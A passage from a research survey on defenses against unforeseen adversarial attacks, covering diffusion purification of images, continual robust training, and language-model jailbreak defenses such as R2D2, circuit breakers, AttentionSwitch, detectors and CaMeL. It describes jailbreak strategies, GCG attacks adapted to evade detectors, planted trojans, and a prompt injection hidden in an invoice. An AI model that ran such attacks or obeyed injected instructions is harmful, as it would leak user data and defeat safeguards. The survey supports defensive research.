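Wang and colleagues used random corruptions, such as blur and altered brightness, as the unseen changes. Accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures was 77.8% for the version with three copies and 75.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Because the corruptions are random, this result is weak evidence of how well the defense handles unseen attacks.

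One of the comparisons also looks unreliable. Wang and colleagues report 45.8% accuracy for multi steepest descent on the corrupted pictures, far below the 75.2% for ordinary adversarial training. But Maini and colleagues, who developed multi steepest descent, had measured 74.2% for it on the same corruption benchmark, close to the 75.0% for their L-infinity network.

### How close these defenses come to knowing the attack

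The perceptual experiments allow a direct comparison with networks trained on the attack being tested. For each dataset, the table uses the perceptual version that most often withstood all the attacks, which was the one using its own features on ImageNet-100 and the one using AlexNet's on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ImageNet-100, trained on this attack | ImageNet-100, perceptual | CIFAR-10, trained on this attack | CIFAR-10, perceptual |
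|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 55.7% | 45.0% | 49.0% | 28.7% |
| L2 | 41.0% | 37.7% | 47.8% | 33.3% |
| JPEG | 74.8% | 53.0% | not tested | not tested |
| StAdv | 65.3% | 51.3% | 53.9% | 64.5% |
| Recoloring | 69.3% | 45.1% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

On ImageNet-100, perceptual training reaches between 65% and 92% of the accuracy of specialists, the models trained on the attack being tested. On CIFAR-10 it scores above the specialists under StAdv and recoloring, which surprised Laidlaw and colleagues, but well below them under the two norm-bounded attacks. The two higher scores may partly reflect weak specialists, because training at a different attack strength from the one tested sometimes works better. Kang and colleagues tried other strengths for this reason when they measured what training on an attack can achieve.

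None of the other methods closes the gap across varied attacks either. On the 2019 benchmark, the best specialist scored above 80 under every attack and often above 90, while joint training on two norms averaged 50.9 on the held-out attacks. The 2025 method beats ordinary L-infinity training under L-infinity attacks, by 46.2% to 44.4% on the smaller network, but one of its copies was trained on those attacks.

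## Defenses that change after training

The image defenses described so far are fixed before the classifier is attacked. The 2021 paper also suggested defenses that change at test time, and researchers have pursued this in two ways. Some methods alter each incoming image, or the network itself, before classifying it. Others update the model after someone finds a new attack.

### Purifying each picture

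The best-known method of the first kind is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built from a diffusion model that turns noise into clean pictures. DiffPure first adds random noise to the incoming picture $x_a$, whether or not anyone has attacked it:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noising time $t^*$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and brightness runs from −1 to 1, an L-infinity change of 8 levels out of 255 shifts a pixel by about 0.06, while the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The noise hides the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model replaces it with plausible detail learned from clean pictures.

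The defender doesn't have to specify an attack, and the classifier needs no retraining. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never moves the distribution of attacked pictures further from that of clean ones, whatever the attack. But noise also makes pictures of cats and dogs more alike, so too much of it removes the differences the classifier relies on along with the attack. The best amount depended on the attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack has to guess how much to add. On CIFAR-10, the best noising time was 0.075 for L-infinity changes, 0.1 for L2 changes and 0.15 for StAdv, which moves pixels.

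With a single noising time of 0.125, DiffPure was 88.2% accurate on clean pictures, 70.0% under L-infinity attacks, 70.9% under L2 and 55.0% under StAdv. Perceptual adversarial training, which covers changes people barely notice, had reached 82.4%, 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4% respectively. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and that it can't handle color-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to color.

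### Stronger attacks on purifiers

These scores depend on how well the attacker can compute gradients through the purifier. *DiffAttack* (2023) names three obstacles: the gradients can vanish or explode, the long chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and the noise differs on every run. Nie and colleagues had saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation, but numerical errors can make that gradient inaccurate.

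In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps, which let them compute gradients directly, and averaged the gradients over 20 random runs. Under L-infinity changes of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the same attack used the adjoint method. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. Under L2 changes of up to 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy was 79.5%.

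Much of the remaining protection comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that randomness matters in both the noising and the denoising. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under L-infinity attacks was 39.9% with deterministic denoising and 70.6% with random denoising.

Randomness is a weak protection if the attacker can try again. Suppose an attacked picture fools the classifier after 10% of purifications. A test that purifies it once will usually count the defense as successful, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that testing with one purification understates this risk. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) also corrected errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients, and measured robust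 accuracy below 17.2%.

Kassis and colleagues then tried a fairer version of the defense, which purifies several copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. This recovered part of the accuracy lost under norm-bounded attacks. They then reduced its accuracy to about 0% with low-frequency changes, which alter neighboring pixels together. DiffPure's designers had expected noise to smooth away small local patterns, but broad, gentle changes survive it much better. Purification doesn't require specifying an attack, but it still relies on an assumption about what attacks look like.

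*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers rarely restore the original picture, which is another reason for caution. They mostly smooth the attacker's change or push it in another direction, so a correct label depends on how the classifier responds to the altered picture.

Other test-time defenses have fared no better. Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked nine of them, not including DiffPure, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). Seven of the nine alter the picture, and two alter the network's internal computation. The table shows five of the nine, all tested on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity changes of up to 8 levels.

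| What the defense does for each picture | Reported accuracy | Accuracy when re-tested | Same classifier without the defense | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoises it with a score-based generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| Adjusts it with an auxiliary self-supervised network | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Adjusts it with help from a collection of other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
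| Adjusts it by a hand-designed rule | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Lets the network's features settle at a stable point | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |

All nine original papers had overestimated accuracy, and four of the defenses made an already robust classifier slightly worse. The one large gain came from the score-based purifier, a close relative of DiffPure. It raised an undefended classifier's accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, and Lee and Kim measured 33.5% for it. Croce and colleagues tested only norm-bounded changes, so their results don't show how these defenses handle warps or color shifts, but a defense that is claimed to protect against any attack has to withstand the standard ones too.

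### Blur, patches and warps

*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested purifiers on changes that are hard to treat as a little added noise, such as blurring a picture, covering its middle with a patch, or warping it by moving pixels around. Its method searches simultaneously for a likely clean picture and the settings of the blur, patch or warp that would turn that picture into the one received. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

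| Defense | Blur | Patch | Warp | Added noise pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 59.4% | 69.7% | 23.1% | 79.1% |
| NAPPure, told the type of change | 66.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
| NAPPure, told only that it is one of the four | 60.5% | 76.4% | 25.4% | 76.6% |

DiffPure was by far the weakest under warps. NAPPure doubled DiffPure's accuracy on warps when given the type of change, but most of the gain disappeared when it had to consider all four types. The version that considered all four did better on traffic signs, averaging 59.3% compared with 47.6% for DiffPure. Both versions need a list of possible types in advance, so neither is a defense against unforeseen attacks.

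The absolute figures are probably too high. The last column uses the same L-infinity limit as Lee and Kim's test, in which DiffPure kept 46.8%. Nan and colleagues used a different diffusion model, but a gap of more than 30 points suggests that their attack method, which they also used in the other columns, was much weaker.

Newer purifiers still define unseen attacks narrowly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) fine-tunes its purifier on L-infinity attacks and treats L1 and L2 changes as unseen. On CIFAR-10, its best version keeps 65.1% accuracy under L1 changes and 73.6% under L2. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the image toward a blend of versions denoised at different noise levels. It improves on earlier purifiers under L-infinity attacks but has more difficulty with L2 changes. Adding a learned model of the attacker's changes helps, but the defender has to train that model on generated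 attacks, so the defense again depends on known attacks.

Purifiers also exist for text, and according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), no published adaptive attack has broken the two main ones. This is weak evidence that they are robust, since the image purifiers also looked robust until researchers attacked them properly.

### Planning for repair

Sihui Dai and three colleagues at Princeton University take the second route in their 2024 paper *Position*. They note that the best defense on MultiRobustBench scored 3.30% in the worst case, and they doubt that a single model will ever withstand all current and future attacks. They blame the field's usual definition of robustness, which describes a game that ends when an attacker breaks the deployed model. A real defender can learn from the break and deploy a better model.

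They call the missing property resilience and give it four conditions. A resilient defense has low error on clean images and on known attacks. It also has some robustness to a new attack, though its error there may be higher. Within a set time after the new attack appears, that error must fall to the level allowed for known attacks. For example, an operator might accept 30% error on known attacks and 60% on a new one, and require the 60% to fall to 30% within a day.

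*Position* describes several obstacles to updating a defense after training. The defender sees only the altered pictures, without their correct labels or the clean originals. An attacker who knows that the system learns from its inputs can poison it by feeding it harmful examples. A model that learns to resist a new attack may forget how to resist old ones. Adversarial training usually needs many examples, but a quick repair has to work from a few.

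The paper therefore proposes an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns exactly how each new attack works, either because a research group publishes it or because the company's security team finds it. The defender can then apply the attack to its own labeled training pictures, so missing labels and poisoning are no longer problems.

### Learning attacks one after another

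In 2025 Dai and colleagues built a defense for this easier problem, called regularized continual robust training. It trains a classifier on one attack for 100 epochs and then fine-tunes it for 10 epochs whenever a new attack arrives. Both stages minimize the usual adversarial loss plus a penalty:

$$R(h)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2.$$

Here $h$ gives the network's scores for the labels, and $C(x_i)$ contains every version of picture $x_i$ that the attack can produce. The penalty is the furthest the attack can move the scores from those of the clean picture, averaged over $m$ pictures. Variation regularization, the team's earlier penalty, compared the scores of two attacked versions of the same picture.

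The penalty comes from the team's bound on the difference in loss between two attacks, which adds up how far each attack moves the scores. Suppose the bound's constant is 1, sampling error is negligible, and the old attack moves the scores by 0.2 and the new one by 0.9. The losses can then differ by up to 1.1. If fine-tuning cuts the new attack's shift to 0.3 and leaves the old one's unchanged, the limit drops to 0.5, so a low loss under the new attack keeps the loss under the old one fairly low too. When one of the two attacks is a future one, the penalty can reduce only the other attack's shift.

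In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on L2 attacks first, then on StAdv, L-infinity and recoloring attacks. Each fine-tuning batch used one known attack, and attacks the model handled badly were chosen more often. The table shows results for the regularized model.

| Stage | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L-infinity | Recoloring | All four attacks | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
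| Trained on L2 | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% | 17.2 |
| StAdv added | 86.0% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| L-infinity added | 86.6% | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% | 2.9 |
| Recoloring added | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 |

The penalty helped most before any new attack had appeared. A model trained on L2 attacks had 48.2% accuracy under StAdv with the penalty and 2.1% without it. The penalty also reduced forgetting. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on StAdv alone, accuracy under L2 attacks fell by fewer than 8 points with the penalty and by 24 without it.

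But updating a model to resist one attack can weaken it against another. Learning to resist StAdv cut accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 34.0% to 15.4%, and the share of images the model classified correctly under all four attacks fell by half.

The comparison with retraining depends on which hours one counts. The next table gives results after all four attacks are known. Its last column shows the time from the arrival of the fourth attack to a finished model.

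| Method | Clean | Average over attacks | All four attacks | Total hours | Hours after the fourth attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized continual training | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the most damaging attack, no penalty | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 | 8.5 |
| Retraining on the most damaging attack | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Retraining on all attacks, averaged | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 | 51.6 |
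| Retraining on one random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Regularized training has the best average accuracy and the shortest wait after a new attack. However, its worst-case accuracy is not the best, and retraining once with random attacks takes half as much total time. Fine-tuning on the most damaging attack without any penalty takes the same total time as regularized training and has slightly better worst-case accuracy, but each update takes longer and clean accuracy is 4 points lower. Retraining from scratch beat continual training on two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. The clearest advantage of regularized training is therefore its speed after a new attack, which resilience requires.

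Models trained with the penalty still need the repair. Dai and colleagues tested models on twelve attacks, including the eight core attacks from ImageNet-UA. The penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under all twelve from 0.1% to only 5.9% for models trained on L2 attacks, and from 1.3% to 5.5% for models trained on L-infinity attacks.

### From one jailbreak to a thousand

A company that runs a chatbot rarely receives the method behind a new attack, but it may find a few successful jailbreaks in its logs. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied in *Rapid Response* whether a few examples are enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

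Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies. One hides a harmful request in a cipher, another leads the model toward a forbidden topic over several turns, and a third fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, all behind a guard classifier that checks each input. They assumed that the company running the model can recognize a harmful answer after sending it, for instance through a slow review, but not in time to stop it.

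The defense uses a language model to generate more examples from the few jailbreaks it has observed. The model summarizes an observed jailbreak's strategy and writes a new jailbreak in the same style for a different harmful request. The defense makes 1,000 such attempts per strategy. It then fine-tunes the guard on the observed jailbreaks, the generated ones and harmless user queries, and sets the guard's threshold so that the guard refuses about as often as before.

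With one observed example per strategy, this defense cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new jailbreaks of the same kind and by 93.6% on unseen variants. Of 1,000 attempts that would have succeeded before, about 4 would still succeed if they were of the same kind, and about 64 if they were variants. For the cipher attack, the observed example used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code. Much of the reduction came from the generated examples. The average success rate over both test sets was 12% without them and about 1.3% with all of them.

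A simpler defense, in which a language model writes text patterns to filter out jailbreaks, also worked well on jailbreaks of the same kind but lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants than the fine-tuned guard did. This fits the idea that the guard learned something about the strategy beyond its surface form.

The unseen variants are closely related to attacks the guard was trained on, so the 93.6% doesn't show how well it would handle a seventh strategy that nobody has observed. The test jailbreaks also came from sets generated in advance, so no attacker studied the updated guard and adjusted. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might design jailbreaks around it. The low rate of false refusals may also be slightly optimistic, because the harmless queries for training and testing came from the same collection.

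### The time before the repair

Repair is the more realistic aim, since the defender doesn't have to foresee every attack and the results above show that known attacks are much easier to block. It suits cases in which attackers reuse a trick and each use does limited harm. For example, a social media filter that misses an altered image can be updated to block thousands of later copies. Repair is less suited to a face-recognition lock, where one successful attack lets the intruder in, or to a chatbot that could enable great harm with a single answer. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate for such a chatbot.

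Repairing a defense prevents much more harm when someone notices the attack early. Suppose a new jailbreak would succeed 100 times a day for ten days if nobody responded. The company notices after two days, takes another day to update its guard, and then blocks 93.6% of further attempts. About 345 attempts succeed instead of 1,000, and 300 of them come before the update. A perfect updated guard would prevent only about 45 more, while noticing the attack a day earlier would prevent about 94 more.

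The definitions treat this delay differently. For full resilience, *Position* counts time from when the attacker gets the new attack, whereas in the easier problem, which the 2025 method addresses, time is counted from when the defender learns of it. A defense can therefore meet the easier standard while an attacker exploits an unknown weakness for months, provided the error stays within the looser limit for new attacks. Only that limit protects the first victims, and meeting it requires the kind of robustness to unseen attacks that the 2021 paper asked for.

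## Language-model defenses tested on unseen attack types

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers because researchers have to decide for themselves which requests a model should refuse and where one type of attack ends and another begins. With image classifiers, they can ask people whether a picture still shows a cat after an attack.

### What counts as unseen in text

Text has no good equivalent of an Lp norm. Counting changed words doesn't work as a measure, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating a request changes every word and keeps the meaning. The space of possible attacks is also enormous. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Snare* that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens, and that a string can work as a jailbreak without resembling human language.

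People can also disagree about whether a model should refuse a request. A request for encryption code, for example, could come from a security engineer or from someone writing ransomware. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful requests for testing models, and the researchers tried to leave out those usually made for good reasons. They also found that ten minutes of searching with Google was enough to answer about half the requests they sampled from two older test sets, so refusing those requests prevents little harm.

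HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do the harmful task, even if the code it writes doesn't work. This separates a model's refusals from its abilities, but the attack success rate therefore doesn't measure how much harm an attacker could do. With the scoring methods of earlier studies, the number of tokens the model generated could also change success rates by up to 30%.

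Researchers sort attacks into types by hand. HarmBench lists 18 attack methods. Three of them are versions of GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens to add to a request. Another study might count these three as one type and so report fewer unseen types.

### R2D2: training against a moving attack

Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to test R2D2, an early attempt at adversarial training for chatbots. The main obstacle was computing time, since GCG took about 20 minutes on one GPU to generate one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, generating eight new attacks for each of 500 training steps would take over 1,300 GPU-hours.

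R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each step it picks eight, improves them a little against the current model and then trains the model on them. It also replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied. The whole training took 128 GPU-hours. Two of its loss terms concern the attacks:

$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log p(r\mid x).$$

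Here $x$ is the attacked request, $t$ is the harmful reply the attacker wants, $r$ is a fixed refusal, and $p$ is the probability the model gives each reply. The first term is about 2.3 if the model gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 if that probability is 0.1. A third term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it remains useful.

GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's safety-trained chatbot. But across a larger set of attacks, the average success rate was lower against both Llama 2 models than against R2D2.

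Every attack succeeded less often against the model trained with R2D2 than against a similar model trained without it. The gains were smaller against methods unlike GCG, including PAIR, which writes jailbreaks in ordinary prose. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that general robustness may require training against several different attacks. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, while a standard chatbot built on the same base model scored 6.5.

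The wider comparison covered 33 models. Each was vulnerable to at least one attack, and every attack had a low success rate against at least one model. Within a model family, robustness did not change consistently with size between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but it varied a lot between families. This suggests that training methods and data mattered more than size.

### Attacking the model's internal activations

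Latent adversarial training moves the attack inside the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into early layers $f$, which turn an input into a list of activations, and later layers $g$, which turn the activations into an output. The attacker changes the activations:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

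Suppose a sentence produces activations of 0.2 and 0.9, and the L-infinity limit is 0.3. The attack can change them to 0.5 and 0.6, even if no real sentence produces those values. Training therefore covers some internal states that no input could produce. Casper and colleagues hoped it would also cover states that an unforeseen attack might produce. Because activations vary continuously, the attack can use gradients to search for changes directly, which it can't do with words.

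They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training on three tasks. For the two text tasks, ordinary training used attacks on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

| Task and model | Test material absent from training | Latent training compared with ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 | 18 attacks from the benchmark by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues | 68% larger improvement |
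| Finding descriptions of injury, DeBERTa-v3-large | Misleading texts written by people | 1.1% larger improvement |
| Generating text, Llama-2-7b-chat | Undesirable text from two datasets | Better on one dataset, about equal on the other |

The percentages compare gains in the area under a curve that shows the best robustness available at each level of clean performance. They are relative, so 68% doesn't mean that accuracy rose by 68 points.

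The large image result may also be partly due to a weak baseline. Ordinary adversarial training left most of the saved models less robust to the held-out attacks than before, whereas Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues had found that adversarial training with norm limits could help against them. Casper and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which may explain part of the difference. They also chose which layer to attack based on clean and robust performance, so the held-out attacks may have influenced the design.

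In the text-generation task, Casper and colleagues measured how readily the model predicted undesirable text, but did not test jailbreaks. They also planted trojans, hidden behaviors that a chosen keyword triggers, and found that some settings of both latent and ordinary training made these behaviors harder to remove. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), a later version of the method directs the internal attack at particular harmful behaviors, whereas the original attack only raised the loss.

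### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers interrupt the model when it starts to produce harmful text. Every successful jailbreak has to lead to a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so Andy Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers rather than on generated jailbreaks in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024).

During training, the method penalizes cosine similarity between the model's activations on a harmful answer and those of the original model. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If the original activations are 3 and 4, new activations of 4 and 3 have a similarity of 0.96, while 4 and −3 have a similarity of 0. Reducing the similarity to zero disrupts the process that would have produced the harmful answer. A second penalty keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original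 ones.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on attacks absent from its training, including GCG and PAIR. Compliance with harmful requests fell by an average of 87% for a Mistral model and 90% for Llama 3 8B. The method preserves the model's activations on part of the training text. When they removed examples of refusals from that part, robustness rose but the model's general abilities declined.

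One of the original claims soon failed. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to an attack on the model's input embeddings. The paper cautions that the result may not carry over to text-only attacks, since an ordinary chatbot user can't edit embeddings.

### Rejecting attack families left out of training

Later studies also look for signs inside the model that different attacks have in common, and there is some evidence that these exist even in models that read both pictures and text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one dataset to find the average difference between a model's activations when it refused and when it was jailbroken. The same difference also separated jailbreaks from refusals under other kinds of attack.

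*ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to strengthen refusal by adjusting attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw information from other tokens. It leaves the model's own weights unchanged and selects 20% of the heads. A small added function multiplies each selected head's output by a number between 0.2 and 5, which depends on the token the model is processing. This changes the strength of the output but not its direction, so a multiplier of 0.5 turns an output of 2 and −1 into 1 and −0.5.

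In the strictest test, Obidov and colleagues trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. The harmful requests were plain, with no jailbreak technique, so eight of the nine attack types in the test were absent from training. The table averages rejection rates over five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, DeepSeek, OpenChat 3.5, Vicuna and Gemma 3.

| Attack type | Undefended models | AttentionSwitch, trained on plain requests |
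|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4% | 99.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| Six methods that optimize a string of tokens | 74.1% | 96.7% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% |
| All nine types | 71.2% | 96.4% |

The models already refused most plain requests, and AttentionSwitch extended that refusal to disguised ones. Training on GCG attacks instead gave nearly the same average, 97.2%, which suggests the defense doesn't depend much on the form of the training attacks.

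A high rejection rate is of little use if a model also refuses harmless requests. Models given standard safety fine-tuning on 30 examples rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests. AttentionSwitch, trained on plain requests, answered 98.5% of ordinary requests. It wrongly refused 10.3% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about shooting a goal in football, compared with 8.6% for the undefended models.

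Six of the eight unseen types optimize strings of tokens, so the eight are less varied than their number suggests. Obidov and colleagues also tuned AttentionSwitch's settings on a small set that included GCG attacks and jailbreaks written by people, so these two types influenced the defense somewhat even though they were missing from the training examples. The PAIR result is therefore the cleanest evidence that the method protects against a different kind of attack. On DeepSeek, the weakest model in that test, AttentionSwitch rejected 84.7% of PAIR's prompts.

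### A detector that learns only what is normal

A separate detector can block a prompt before the model answers. Guard classifiers such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers train on examples of attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses no jailbreak examples and compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful reference prompts.

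At each layer of the language model, the detector sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. With only four reference prompts, for example, the order might be harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful, so the nearest harmless prompt has rank 3. If a harmless prompt comes first at the next layer, the rank there is 1.

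At each layer, the full detector averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. Harmless prompts usually have low ranks throughout, while jailbreaks tend to move between harmful and harmless neighbors from layer to layer. A standard anomaly detector learns the pattern of ranks for harmless prompts and flags prompts that don't fit it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on ten attacks against each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. The attacks included GCG, PAIR, persuasive prompts and translation into Zulu. On average, the detector scored a randomly chosen jailbreak as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 94% of the time. It was the best of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model.

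That average makes false alarms look like a smaller problem than they are in practice. The next table shows the results for GCG attacks and what they would mean for a service that receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them jailbreaks.

| Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless prompts flagged per day | Jailbreaks missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | about 50,000 | 70 |
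| 1% | 74% | about 10,000 | 260 |
| 0.1% | 19% | about 1,000 | 810 |

At the strictest setting, two other detectors caught even fewer jailbreaks, 12% and 3%. A service that can tolerate very few false alarms would therefore get little protection from any of the three.

For Snare, the third defense from 2026, Du and colleagues choose 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tune the model so that a search for a jailbreak string is drawn toward them. The search then either fails or produces a string containing traps, which a simple filter can recognize. Training uses random strings, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's search method.

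Across three models and five attacks that append a string, 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without leaving a recognizable trace, while 53% succeeded against the undefended models. The filter flagged at most 0.38% of harmless inputs on two models, but between 3.28% and 6.36% on the third. Du and colleagues report that Snare also remains effective against attackers who adapt to it. However, its main tests all involve attackers who add a string to the request, so the defense is less general than it may seem.

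### Limiting what hostile text can do

Prompt injection is a different problem, in which an assistant that reads email or web pages may find instructions there from someone other than its user. Following them could leak data or trigger an unwanted payment. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), limits the effects such instructions can have rather than trying to recognize them.

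One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs, but it can't use tools. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to copy an invoice total into a spreadsheet, and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward all the user's mail. The program has no step for sending mail, and the hidden text can't add one, even if it uses wording nobody has tried before. If the task involves sending something, the policy can still block private data from going to an unauthorized address. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an ordinary sandbox lacks this protection, because a program allowed to send email can send secrets in a plausible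 message.

CaMeL's security guarantee reduces the number of tasks the assistant can complete. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

CaMeL doesn't ensure the information itself is true. The hostile invoice can still cause the second model to report the wrong total, and a malicious email can distort the summary of that email. The design also assumes the user is trustworthy, so it doesn't stop a user from jailbreaking the model. Someone has to write the security policies, and an overly loose policy permits harmful actions.

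The interpreter must also work as intended. It runs a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from Python make information flow hard to verify. The paper proposes a simpler language designed for security. These weaknesses are at least easier to list in advance than every possible hostile instruction.

### High scores on fixed attacks

Unlike CaMeL's guarantee, a score on held-out attacks depends on which prompts the testers used. A fixed prompt may fail because the defense has changed the model, even though a slightly different prompt of the same type would still work. To check for this, Obidov and colleagues reran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models. The table uses the version of AttentionSwitch trained only on plain harmful requests.

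| Attack | Undefended models | AttentionSwitch, fixed prompts | AttentionSwitch, adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% rejected | 95.6% rejected | 88.9% rejected |
| PAIR | 48.9% rejected | 93.8% rejected | 81.5% rejected |

With PAIR, the share of prompts that got past AttentionSwitch tripled, from 6.2% to 18.5%. The defense still gave substantial protection, since 51.1% of PAIR's prompts got past the undefended models.

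The drop was much larger for several older detectors. Zhang and colleagues tested them on Llama 2 with ordinary GCG attacks, then modified GCG with the added aim of evading each detector. False-alarm rates were between 3% and 9% in both tests.

| Detector | Ordinary GCG attacks detected | Adapted GCG attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% |
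| HSF | 38% | 28% |
| Detector by Zhang and colleagues | 95% | 76% |

All of these attacks are versions of GCG, so a detector can fail even against a familiar type of attack once the attacker accounts for the detector. A 2025 re-test of twelve defenses with stronger attackers found the same weakness.

The newest detector's result also warrants some caution. Its ranks have no usable gradient, so Zhang and colleagues guided the attack with three approximate measures of how harmless a prompt looks. They tried 27 combinations of measure and strength, and the most successful both jailbroke the model and escaped detection in 19% of cases. An attacker could try several combinations on the same request, or use a search that needs no gradients. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts at every layer.

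High scores on fixed, held-out attack families are still useful evidence of how well a defense works against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet without changing them. They also show that the defense has learned more than the surface form of its training examples. But they give only an optimistic estimate of its robustness to an attacker who can keep trying against the defended system.

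## Tests by adaptive attackers, automated and human

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail before real attackers do. Developers now use both people and programs for this, to measure how well a defense holds and to produce attacks for training the next model. Researchers have also begun to automate the search for ways to break new defenses. The evidence is best for red-teaming as measurement, and it shows, as earlier work on image classifiers did, that defenses often fail against attackers who adapt to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how such attackers evaded all ten detection methods in one early study of image classifiers, circumvented seven of nine defenses from a single 2018 conference, and broke thirteen more from 2018 to 2020.

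### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

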